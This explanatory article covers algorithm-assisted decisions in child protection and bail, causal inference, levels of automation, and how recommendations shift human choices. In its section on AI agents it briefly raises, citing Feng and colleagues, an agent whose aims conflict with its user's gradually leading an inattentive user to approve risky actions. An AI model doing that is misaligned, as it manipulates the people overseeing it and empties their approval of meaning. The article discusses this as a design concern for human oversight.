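# How algorithms change the causes and effects of human decisions

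## The steps from input to outcome

In algorithm-assisted decision-making, a computer gives a person a prediction or advice about a case before the person decides what to do. Doctors use such tools to read scans, judges use them at bail hearings, and child-protection workers use them to choose which families to visit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. In most of these settings, a person makes the final decision. An accurate algorithm can therefore leave results unchanged if the person ignores it, and a result that seems to come from the person's judgment may depend a good deal on the algorithm.

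In an invented example, a child-protection office receives 100 reports a week and has the staff to investigate 30. A tool uses the family's past records to score each report's risk from 1 to 20, and five of the 100 reports get each score. The manager has decided that the screen should display advice to investigate any report that scores 15 or more, which selects the 30 reports the office can handle. One week a teacher reports that a seven-year-old comes to school hungry and without a coat.

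| Step | Letter | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | | The teacher's report and the family's records reach the office |
| Score | | The tool gives the report a 9 |
| Recommendation | A | Under the manager's rule, the screen advises no investigation |
| Choice | H | The worker reads the report and the advice, and picks no investigation |
| Decision | D | The office closes the report |
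| Outcome | Y | Two months later the child, alone at home, breaks an arm |

Z represents provision, meaning whether the worker sees the algorithm's output for this report (Z = 1) or not (Z = 0). A, H and D equal 1 for an investigation and 0 for none. Y equals 1 for an injury.

### From score to recommendation

A real office in Colorado works much like the invented one, except that it has no rule. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe teams of about five social workers who meet each weekday morning to review new reports. Someone reads the allegation aloud, then one member looks up the score, and the team talks until it agrees. The teams send about 30 percent of reports to an investigator. The score corresponds to the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years: less than 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15, and 48 percent at 20. Whether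 to send an investigator this week also depends on how many investigators there are, how much harm a needless visit does, and what the law requires. In Colorado, a clear allegation of sexual abuse calls for an investigation even if the family has no history and therefore a low score.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a rule linking scores from its Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, to default decisions about child welfare reports. According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the software preselects an investigation under a "high-risk protocol" when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household. It preselects no investigation when the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are aged seven or older. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. For all other reports, the worker sees the score without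 a recommendation.

The rule has changed over the years, and the changes show that a recommendation depends on much more than the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's first version, which had one model for removal from home and another for a repeat report. The worker saw the highest score from either model, but only a removal score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", which a worker could override only with a supervisor's approval. A family could therefore have a 20 on the screen from the repeat-report model and get no recommendation. A household whose only child was 16, with a removal score of 18, got the label under the first rule but would not under the later one. A fault in the database queries also returned zeros for some inputs, which moved some reports' scores across the threshold.

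In Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment gives judges deciding bail three scores, for the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, including the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. Two counties with different tolerance could therefore get opposite recommendations for the same person with the same scores.

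Strictly, an override is a choice that departs from a recommendation. The Colorado teams receive a score without a recommendation, so they can disagree with the score but not override it.

### Choices that come before the first report

Before a worker sees a score, other people have decided what the tool predicts, which records it uses, and how the score appears on the screen.

Harm to a child is hard to observe, so both child-protection tools predict removal from home, which agencies do record. Allegheny dropped its repeat-report model because, the county found, high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm, since it is a decision by an agency and a court. Yet *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county DHS's public page on the tool, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm.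 *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a loop in which the tool influences which families the county investigates, and so which children it removes, and those removals are then used to judge the tool's accuracy.

The training data imposed other limits. Allegheny's developers used nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and 800 items of administrative data. The Colorado model was built from about 500,000 child-referrals from the same years. It leaves out the new allegation because the text of incoming reports does not reach the servers that compute the score. If the invented office's tool works the same way, its score of 9 does not reflect the hunger or the missing coat, which the worker knows about.

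Some choices that look technical affect how families are scored and labeled. Allegheny's developers called one threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary", but the ACLU's auditors note that this threshold could have determined whether a family's mental-health diagnoses or past eligibility for public benefits counted toward its score. The county also assigns each household the score of its highest-scoring child. In the auditors' example, a report concerns a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings score 10 and 18, and the whole family falls under the high-risk protocol. By their calculation, that protocol labels 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households high risk.

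Someone also has to decide to have a tool. Allegheny County sought proposals in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, who also led the work on the Colorado tool. The county commissioned an ethical review and two evaluations, and says it engaged the community as part of its preparations. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the county's official documents, gives a less favourable account of whose views counted. The outside parties in the process evaluation include service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but the study found no document that describes the designers receiving objections from affected families and accepting or rejecting them.

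### Choices and outcomes that did not happen

Finding the tool's effect in the seven-year-old's case requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians make this comparison using potential outcomes, the values a choice or an event would take under each option, including the option nobody took. H(1) is the worker's choice if she sees the tool's output, and H(0) is her choice on the same report if she does not. Y(1) is the outcome if the office investigates, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not.

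The worker saw the output and chose not to investigate, so H(1) = 0. The child broke an arm without an investigation, so Y(0) = 1. Nobody can ever observe H(0) or Y(1) for this report. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the name Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference for the impossibility of observing the same unit both with and without a treatment. He described two ways around it. One is to assume that a unit, such as a piece of equipment, behaves the same today as it did yesterday, and compare the two days. That assumption isn't reasonable for a child. The other is to estimate an average effect by comparing many units that got the treatment with similar units that did not.

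Where the worker has the last word, D equals H, and the effect of showing her the output on this child's injury is

Y(H(1)) − Y(H(0)) = [H(1) − H(0)] × [Y(1) − Y(0)].

If either bracket is zero, the tool made no difference to the child. Suppose instead that the worker would have investigated without the advice (H(0) = 1) and that a visit would have prevented the injury (Y(1) = 0). Then the product is (0 − 1) × (0 − 1) = 1, which means the injury would not have happened without the advice.

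The tool can still be useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its output leads the office to visit six families it would have passed over and to pass over six it would have visited, so the total stays at 30. If the added visits prevent injuries in two families, and one of the dropped visits would have prevented an injury, the office ends the week with one fewer injury, even though the seven-year-old may be the child injured because a visit was dropped.

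Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomized by household whether the team had access to the scores of 4,681 children. Children who were reported again kept their original assignment. This design gives the average effect of providing scores but not, by itself, the average effect of an investigation, because the teams still chose whom to investigate. An office cannot estimate the effect of an investigation from its own records either. The hypothetical office observes Y(1) only for the 30 families it visits and Y(0) only for the other 70, and its workers chose the 30 because they looked worse. This is called the selective labels problem.

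The formula assumes that the output affects the child only through the worker's choice. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that the corresponding assumption for bail fails if the judge tells the defendant about the recommendation, because knowing it may change how the defendant behaves. Both child-protection agencies guard against this by withholding the score from investigators, although in Colorado an investigator could in principle have found it in the team's notes. The formula also assumes that each report can be treated separately. With 30 places, visiting one family can mean not visiting another, and what a worker saw last month may shape her choice today. Wang and Baiocchi therefore let the person's choice depend on the whole record of which earlier cases came with the output.

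Some research papers use different notation. Ben-Michael and colleagues and Wang and Baiocchi both write D for the person's choice, which we call H, and Wang and Baiocchi write R for the recommendation. One letter is enough when the person's choice takes effect, but the choice and the final decision can differ. If an Allegheny call worker wants to close a "mandatory" report and a supervisor refuses, then H = 0 and D = 1. Other systems act unless a person objects in time, so there may be no H to record.

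### Causes in general and the cause of one event

Whether unheeded reports tend to end in injury is a question of what philosophers call type causation, and whether closing this report caused this broken arm is a question of token causation. According to *From Type to Token* (2026), regularities across a population support a claim about a kind of event, while a claim about a single event rests on what would have happened in that case under other conditions.

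Courts also face this distinction. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a suit by more than three thousand women who said that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams and open to consideration at 80, and it held that the two women whose cases served as tests could not establish the specific claim. Dawid and Musio point out that the specific claim is odd because, even if everyone agrees that a woman took the drug and fell ill, it remains uncertain whether the drug caused her illness.

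Good data on averages reduce that uncertainty but don't remove it. In an invented example, ten of 100 children like the seven-year-old would be injured if the office visited nobody, and eight if it visited everyone. If visits prevent two injuries and cause none, the chance that a visit would have spared a given child among the ten is one in five. But the totals would be the same if visits prevented all ten injuries and caused eight among the other children, and then a visit would certainly have spared each of the ten. The second case is far-fetched, but the averages alone cannot rule it out.

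Any such answer also depends on which influences the investigator includes in the causal diagram. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021) illustrate this with the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car with a distracted safety driver killed a pedestrian. They draw three diagrams of the crash, in which the driver can steer the car directly, only through the software, or not at all. In the third diagram, the driver is not a cause of anything the car did.

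### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, which people often mix up when they argue about algorithms. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts four of them from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

- **Role responsibility** is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the worker's duty to read each report.
- **Causal responsibility** is the part that a person's or a system's action played in bringing about the outcome, apart from any question of fault.
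- **Legal responsibility** is liability under the law to punishment or to the payment of compensation.
- **Moral responsibility** is the position of someone who acted voluntarily, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and may have to answer for it or deserve blame.

According to Porter and colleagues, a tool can have tasks and can be a cause, but it cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. They treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for both legal liability and moral responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, observe that an operator with full authority to overrule a system may still have little effect on its results, and may bear all the legal responsibility when something goes wrong.

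The seven-year-old's case raises three questions: how the 9 and the advice that came with it affected the worker's choice, how the algorithm changed the effect her choice could have on the child, and to whom the broken arm can be attributed.

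## Levels at which people and algorithms share a decision

In the invented office, the worker could have sent an investigator to the seven-year-old's home regardless of the advice on the screen. In another office, the computer might close every report that scores 9 before anyone reads it. The best-known ranking of such arrangements is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles that use sensors and mechanical arms to find and recover objects. A person supervises while the computer carries out parts of the job by itself. The table paraphrases the levels as later writers usually quote them.

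| Level | What the computer does | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The worker reads the report and decides without the tool |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen lists closing the report, phoning the school, offering help and investigating |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists two of the four |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen advises an investigation, or advises against one |
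| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The computer assigns an investigator when the worker clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The computer assigns one after an hour unless the worker stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The worker gets a notice each time |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The worker can look the case up |
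| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The worker gets a notice in some cases |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | The worker never hears of the case |

Many people use a coarser scale with three steps. Up to level 5, a person is in the loop, meaning that nothing happens until that person approves. At level 6, the person is on the loop, meaning that the system goes ahead unless the person stops it. From level 7 upward, the person is out of the loop, although at level 7 the worker might still call the investigator back before the visit.

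### Separate levels for separate functions

The ten levels rank only how the person and the computer choose an action and carry it out. A Colorado team, which gets a risk score and no advice, would therefore be at level 1, the same as an office with no computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have four different levels.

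In the invented office, automation of the first two functions is high for the family's records, which the tool fetches and turns into a score, but zero for the teacher's report, which only the worker reads. The third function is at level 4, because the screen shows one recommended action. The fourth is manual, since an investigator has to drive to the house. Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model to guide designers, who should first ask how a proposed mix of levels would affect the performance of the people working with it, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

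For a yes-or-no decision, offices can choose how much the output influences the third function. They can show no output (Z = 0), a score alone, or a recommendation, or they can adopt a binding rule, under which the recommendation takes effect without anyone choosing. Allegheny County's preselected defaults fall between a recommendation and a binding rule, because someone has to act to depart from them. Its earlier "mandatory" label was closer to a binding rule, since a worker also needed a supervisor's consent to depart from it. An office can also use different options for different reports, as Allegheny does.

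### The user's role with an AI agent

AI agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps, such as browsing the web, running code and writing documents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

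An operator plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, perhaps handing over the reading and keeping the data analysis, and can take over any part at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, and can pause it and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit its work or take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent, for example when it reaches a login page or needs confirmation of the report's format. An observer can only read a log of the agent's activity and switch the agent off.

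The model, tools and computer are the same in all five versions, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from the agent's capability. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act intentionally. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

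A role such as approver describes the whole task, but the agent makes many smaller decisions along the way, and the approver has a say in only a few. The agent partly determines which ones. Even if a developer tells it to ask before any consequential action, it has to judge which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also count any AI system that calls on another as a "user", such as a chatbot that sends a question to a medical agent, so the approver may not be a person.

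### Five rules for a single decision

Each way of sharing a single yes-or-no decision is a rule that gives the decision D for every combination of the worker's choice H and the tool's recommendation A. Here, a report is "flagged" if the tool recommends an investigation (A = 1).

- **Advice** (D = H): the worker's choice takes effect. Judges in Dane County decide bail this way.
- **Agreement** (D = H and A): the office investigates only if the tool flags the report and the worker picks an investigation.
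- **Either suffices** (D = H or A): one of the two is enough. Allegheny's first version came close to this whenever a supervisor refused to lift the "mandatory" label, since the worker could open an unlabelled report but could not close a labelled one.
- **Veto**: a flagged report goes to an investigator unless the worker objects.
- **Routing**: the tool settles the clear cases and passes the rest to the worker.

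A choice is pivotal if a different choice would have changed the decision, with all else held fixed. Of the 100 reports, the tool flags the 30 that score 15 or more. When the worker and the tool must both agree to open a report, the other 70 stay closed whatever she picks, so her choice is pivotal in the 30. When either can open a report, the 30 flagged reports go to an investigator anyway, so her choice is pivotal in the other 70. Under advice it is pivotal in all 100, and under a binding rule in none. For routing, suppose the tool opens every report that scores 18 to 20 (15 reports), closes every report that scores 1 to 12 (60 reports), and passes the remaining 25 to the worker, whose choice is pivotal in those 25.

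The table also uses the invented assumption that the worker would pick 30 reports herself, 20 of which the tool also flags. She would therefore close ten flagged reports and open ten unflagged ones. For now, her choices stay the same under every rule.

| Rule | Reports in which the worker's choice is pivotal | Investigations that week | Reports in which D differs from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 100 | 30 | 20 |
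| Agreement | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Veto | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Routing | 25 | 20 to 40 | 0 to 20 |
| Binding rule | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The figures for routing are ranges because they depend on where on the scale the worker and the tool disagree.

The office can handle only 30 investigations, so if it changes the rule, it has to change something else too. The "either suffices" rule produces ten more investigations than the staff can carry out, and requiring agreement produces ten fewer. A manager who wants to require agreement and still use the staff fully has to flag more reports. Lowering the threshold from 15 to 12 flags 45 reports, and the worker's choice is then pivotal in all 45. The person who sets the threshold therefore also determines how often the worker's choice can matter.

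The count is also made separately for each report. When the algorithm only advised the worker, the worker could have sent an investigator to any of the 100 families, but not to all of them.

The seven-year-old's report scored 9, so the tool did not flag it. Under advice, or if either the worker or the tool is enough to start an investigation, the worker could have got the child a visit. Under the other rules she could not, and under routing she would never have seen the report. When both must agree to investigate, the tool's recommendation can be pivotal too, as it is in the 30 reports that the worker picks. In the 60 reports that the worker would not pick and the tool does not flag, including the seven-year-old's, neither is pivotal, because if one changed, the other would still prevent an investigation.

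### When the person does nothing

Agreement and veto have identical rows in the table because they are the same function of H and A. Under both, a flagged report leads to an investigation if the worker wants one and to none if she doesn't. If she doesn't answer, because she is ill or busy or never opens the message, the investigation goes ahead under a veto but not under agreement, which requires her approval.

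| Recommendation | Worker's response | Approval required | Veto allowed | Default she can change either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Wants an investigation | Investigate | Investigate | Investigate |
| Investigate | Wants none | Close | Close | Close |
| Investigate | None | Close | Investigate | Investigate |
| Close | Wants an investigation | Close | Close | Investigate |
| Close | Wants none | Close | Close | Close |
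| Close | None | Close | Close | Close |

The last column describes a preselected answer like Allegheny's. The worker can override it, just as she can override advice, but the recommendation becomes the decision if she does nothing.

The difference can be large. Suppose the worker gets to only 18 of the 30 reports flagged in a week, and wants to investigate 12 of them and close six. If the office requires her approval, it opens 12 investigations. If it gives her a veto, it opens 24, because the 12 reports she never looked at are investigated too. If she would have investigated eight of those and closed four, requiring approval leaves eight families without a visit she would have ordered, while the veto sends investigators to four families she would have left alone.

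In the 12 unread reports, H has no value, and the worker's part in the result is an omission. The same could happen with the report on the seven-year-old. Suppose the office closes low-scoring reports after a day unless someone objects, and the worker is on leave that day. The report closes and the child later breaks an arm, though nobody chose not to investigate. An inquiry into the injury would have to ask about something the worker did not do, and about the manager's decision to close reports when nobody objects. In the 2018 Arizona crash, the Uber test car would keep driving unless the safety driver intervened, and she was distracted, so her part in the crash was also mostly an omission.

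### Authority and influence

Authority is the right to decide, and influence is how much the result varies with a party's choice. In the advice arrangement, the worker has full authority, and her choice determines the result in all 100 reports. But if she always follows the tool, the office investigates the same 30 families as it would under a binding rule, and anyone who knew the recommendations could predict every decision without knowing anything about her. The worker in the earlier table, who picks reports herself, has the same authority, but her decision differs from the recommendation in 20 reports.

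A count of pivotal choices therefore measures authority and sets an upper limit on influence. Measuring influence requires looking at what the person chooses across many cases. Douer and Meyer do this when they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate the human share of a result.

A worker who always agrees with the tool isn't necessarily careless. One worker may read every report closely and agree with the tool 100 times in a week, while another agrees 100 times by clicking through without reading. Their records are the same, but they would act differently if a database fault put false scores on the screen. To tell them apart, the office would have to know what each would choose if the recommendation were different.

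A tool that only advises has no authority over the decision. But if the worker always follows it, the decisions vary with its scores, the manager's threshold, and the developers' choice of which records count. The worker therefore signs decisions that the manager's and developers' earlier choices determine.

This distinction affects how companies assess the risk of AI agents. Feng and colleagues point out that some AI companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to carry out certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a sign of danger. An agent that needs a user's approval at one step would be rated safer than one that needs none, but the two carry similar risks if users can enable the first with a simple click. They also ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and how to detect when an agent whose aims conflict with its user's is gradually leading an inattentive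 user to approve risky actions.

### What the levels predict about performance

Researchers have also used levels of automation to predict how well people will perform. The main prediction is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the system works, but worsen performance when it fails, because people lose track of what is going on.

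The chief evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, by a team that included Christopher Wickens and Linda Onnasch. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated those ranks with performance. The correlation averaged 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, roughly the step from showing a score to showing a recommendation. The correlation across that step was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments that included it tested performance after a breakdown. The result suggests that a recommendation may weaken people's readiness to decide alone more than a score does, but two experiments are too few to establish that.

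Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied control rooms in realistic simulators for about twenty years, doubt in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the predictions hold outside the laboratory. They note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Those four showed no consistent relationship between automation and routine performance, with correlations of −0.82, 0, 0 and 1.

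They had also run their own experiment, published in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

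Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns automation that stops working or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed, but the automation kept guiding crews through their procedures, and help that keeps working during an emergency could well improve performance. They also objected that the measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current readings. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect, and the crews' own ratings of how far automation had put them out of touch did fit the prediction. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the critics answered each point and kept their conclusion.

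The objection about the valve seems to rule out this experiment as a test of the effect. The critics' other point still holds, since few experiments have tested the effect on experts doing their real work. Even Wickens and colleagues say the question is open in such settings.

A second dispute is over whether levels help designers at all. David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who had helped develop one such scale, opened a journal's special issue with a list of criticisms. One of them, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, is that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". The decision rules support this criticism, since two offices can both be at level 4 even if workers in one always follow the advice and workers in the other sometimes depart from it.

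Kaber wanted to keep the levels and make them finer. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. They cited several airlines that had written policies ranking cockpit automation in a strict order of levels. The airlines dropped these policies after some experience, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that form no single order. Jamieson and Skraaning also described a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful and nobody said yes. Wickens (2017) defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that designers can simplify or elaborate the model to meet some of Kaber's concerns.

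Splitting the scale into four functions partly answers the airlines' complaint, because it drops the single order. But it still treats the work as something to divide between two parties, and shows little of how each depends on the other. In the seven-year-old's case, a good decision needs both the tool's score, which reflects years of records that the worker has no time to read, and what the teacher reported, which only the worker knows. Two offices could both be at level 4 even if one showed the worker which records raised the score, so that she could judge what the new allegation adds, and the other showed her only the advice. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who design robots that work alongside people, have argued that design should start from this kind of interdependence.

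Generative AI raises further doubts about how far the older findings apply. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (catlab, 2026) notes that a chatbot can automate all four functions at once, on any subject, for people with no training, whereas researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in bounded tasks. That training was often brief, since most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students, but the experiments still differ greatly from present use. It remains an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds for chatbots, grows stronger or changes form.

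Users of AI agents may not know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which participants were unsure what the agent could do and what their own part was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go in acting on it.

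## How a recommendation changes a person's choice

The worker in the hypothetical office read about a hungry child without a coat, saw a recommendation not to investigate, and closed the report. The recommendation could have affected her choice in four ways.

The recommendation may have given her new information, since advice against a visit is some evidence that the family is at lower risk than the teacher's report suggests. It may have changed the consequences of being wrong, since a mistake made against the advice is harder to explain to a manager than one made in line with it. It may have shifted her attention, perhaps from the missing coat to the family's short record. Or she may have followed it out of habit, or because other reports were waiting. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated output even when better evidence contradicts it.

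These channels often work together, but they predict different things.

| Channel | What changes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Her estimate of the risk | No effect if she already knows what the tool's output would add |
| Cost of being wrong | How much risk she accepts before she acts | An effect even if the advice adds nothing to what she knows, and a larger one under scrutiny |
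| Attention | Which facts she weighs | Other evidence counts for less, even in cases where she rejects the advice |
| Habit or time pressure | Whether she weighs the facts at all | She follows wrong advice almost as readily as right advice |

The model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows that information and the losses from mistakes affect different parts of a decision. As an invented example, suppose that a needless visit causes a loss of 1, a missed injury causes a loss of 9, and a visit always prevents the injury. If the worker puts the chance of an injury at p, closing the report has an expected loss of 9p and investigating has an expected loss of 1 − p. Investigating has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. New information changes p, while a change in her losses from mistakes moves the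 10 percent threshold. Attention changes p by changing the facts she uses to estimate it. With automation bias, she may not compare the expected losses at all.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Most agencies introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but judges in Kentucky had the score before the recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 first bail decisions there between March 2011 and June 2013. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a checklist of questions mostly about criminal history and was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). Judges heard the level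 but not the points.

On June 8, 2011, a state law added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

The legislature wanted to reduce the number of people in jail, and the threshold of 14 points for recommending leniency reflects that. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent. A threshold of 4 points would have matched what they were already doing.

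If recommendations work only by giving information, the law should have had no effect, because the recommendation follows automatically from a risk level the judge already knows. If recommendations change the consequences of mistakes for judges, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

Albright tested these predictions with two designs. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group it doesn't. Relative to high-risk cases, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, from a base of 31 percent. Lenient bail rose at every risk score from 0 to 13.

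The other design, called differences-in-discontinuities, looks only at cases near the threshold, where defendants with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not. After the law, defendants with the lower score were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. But judges also heard "moderate" for defendants just below the line and "high" for those just above it, and those just above were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, which is about 40 percent of the 16 percent rate of lenient bail at a score of 14.

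Before the law, officers could leave out the risk level, but afterwards they had to discuss it, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing a level they would not have heard before. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges used the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

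The recommendation's own effect is 6.2 − 0.2L points, where L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". L is at most 8.1, because 80 percent of it cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. The recommendation therefore increases lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk points. They had no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions, so a judge could have learned little from the label "low risk". The share given lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a base of 66 percent.

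Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that if a released defendant commits a crime, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Judges in New York have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Officials can also face more blame when a decision departs from a recommendation. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

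The study gives strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges. The evidence that liability was the reason is weaker, because the law also required judges to give a reason for departing from the advice, which takes a little effort, and showed them what the legislature wanted, which some may have felt bound to respect. Either change could have made judges more lenient even if none of them worried about blame. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates for that period are imprecise.

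### Advice as a default that is costly to leave

McLaughlin and Spiess model the cost channel by adding a penalty for errors made against the advice. In the invented office, suppose that advice to close a report adds 1 unit to the cost of a needless visit, because the manager will ask the worker why she ignored the advice. Her threshold for investigating rises from 10 percent to (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 9), or 18 percent. If she puts the seven-year-old's risk at 12 percent after taking the advice into account, she would investigate without the penalty and close the report with it. If advice to investigate instead adds 10 units to the cost of a missed injury, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5 percent.

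In Albright's model, advice instead reduces the penalty for a mistake when the judge has followed it. If advice to close a report halves the penalty for a missed injury, from 9 to 4.5, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 4.5), which is also 18 percent. A record of choices therefore can't show whether people are afraid to depart from advice or feel protected when they follow it.

The penalty for wrongly departing from a recommendation could come from audits and public criticism, or from how the person feels about the error. In psychology, prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation sets that reference point, an error made by departing from the recommendation feels worse than the same error made by following it.

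In either case, the penalty falls on the worker and is separate from any harm to the child or the family. McLaughlin and Spiess show that such a penalty makes people follow advice too often, so their private knowledge affects the decision less. They suggest giving a recommendation less often when people are penalized for rejecting it, and giving none when the algorithm is unsure. If the invented office's screen had shown no advice for scores from 9 to 14, the worker could have acted on the hunger and the missing coat without overruling a recommendation.

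The cost channel also predicts that people will follow advice more when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct rates barely changed, so following the advice more closely did not noticeably improve decisions. The result is consistent with the cost channel but does not isolate its effect, because an election could also make judges harsher whatever the advice.

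### What people do when they override

A person may override a tool because she disagrees with it about who is riskiest, or because she agrees but wants to act on more or fewer cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have followed if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who only wanted a different release rate would match the algorithm on this measure, and one who predicted misconduct better would beat it.

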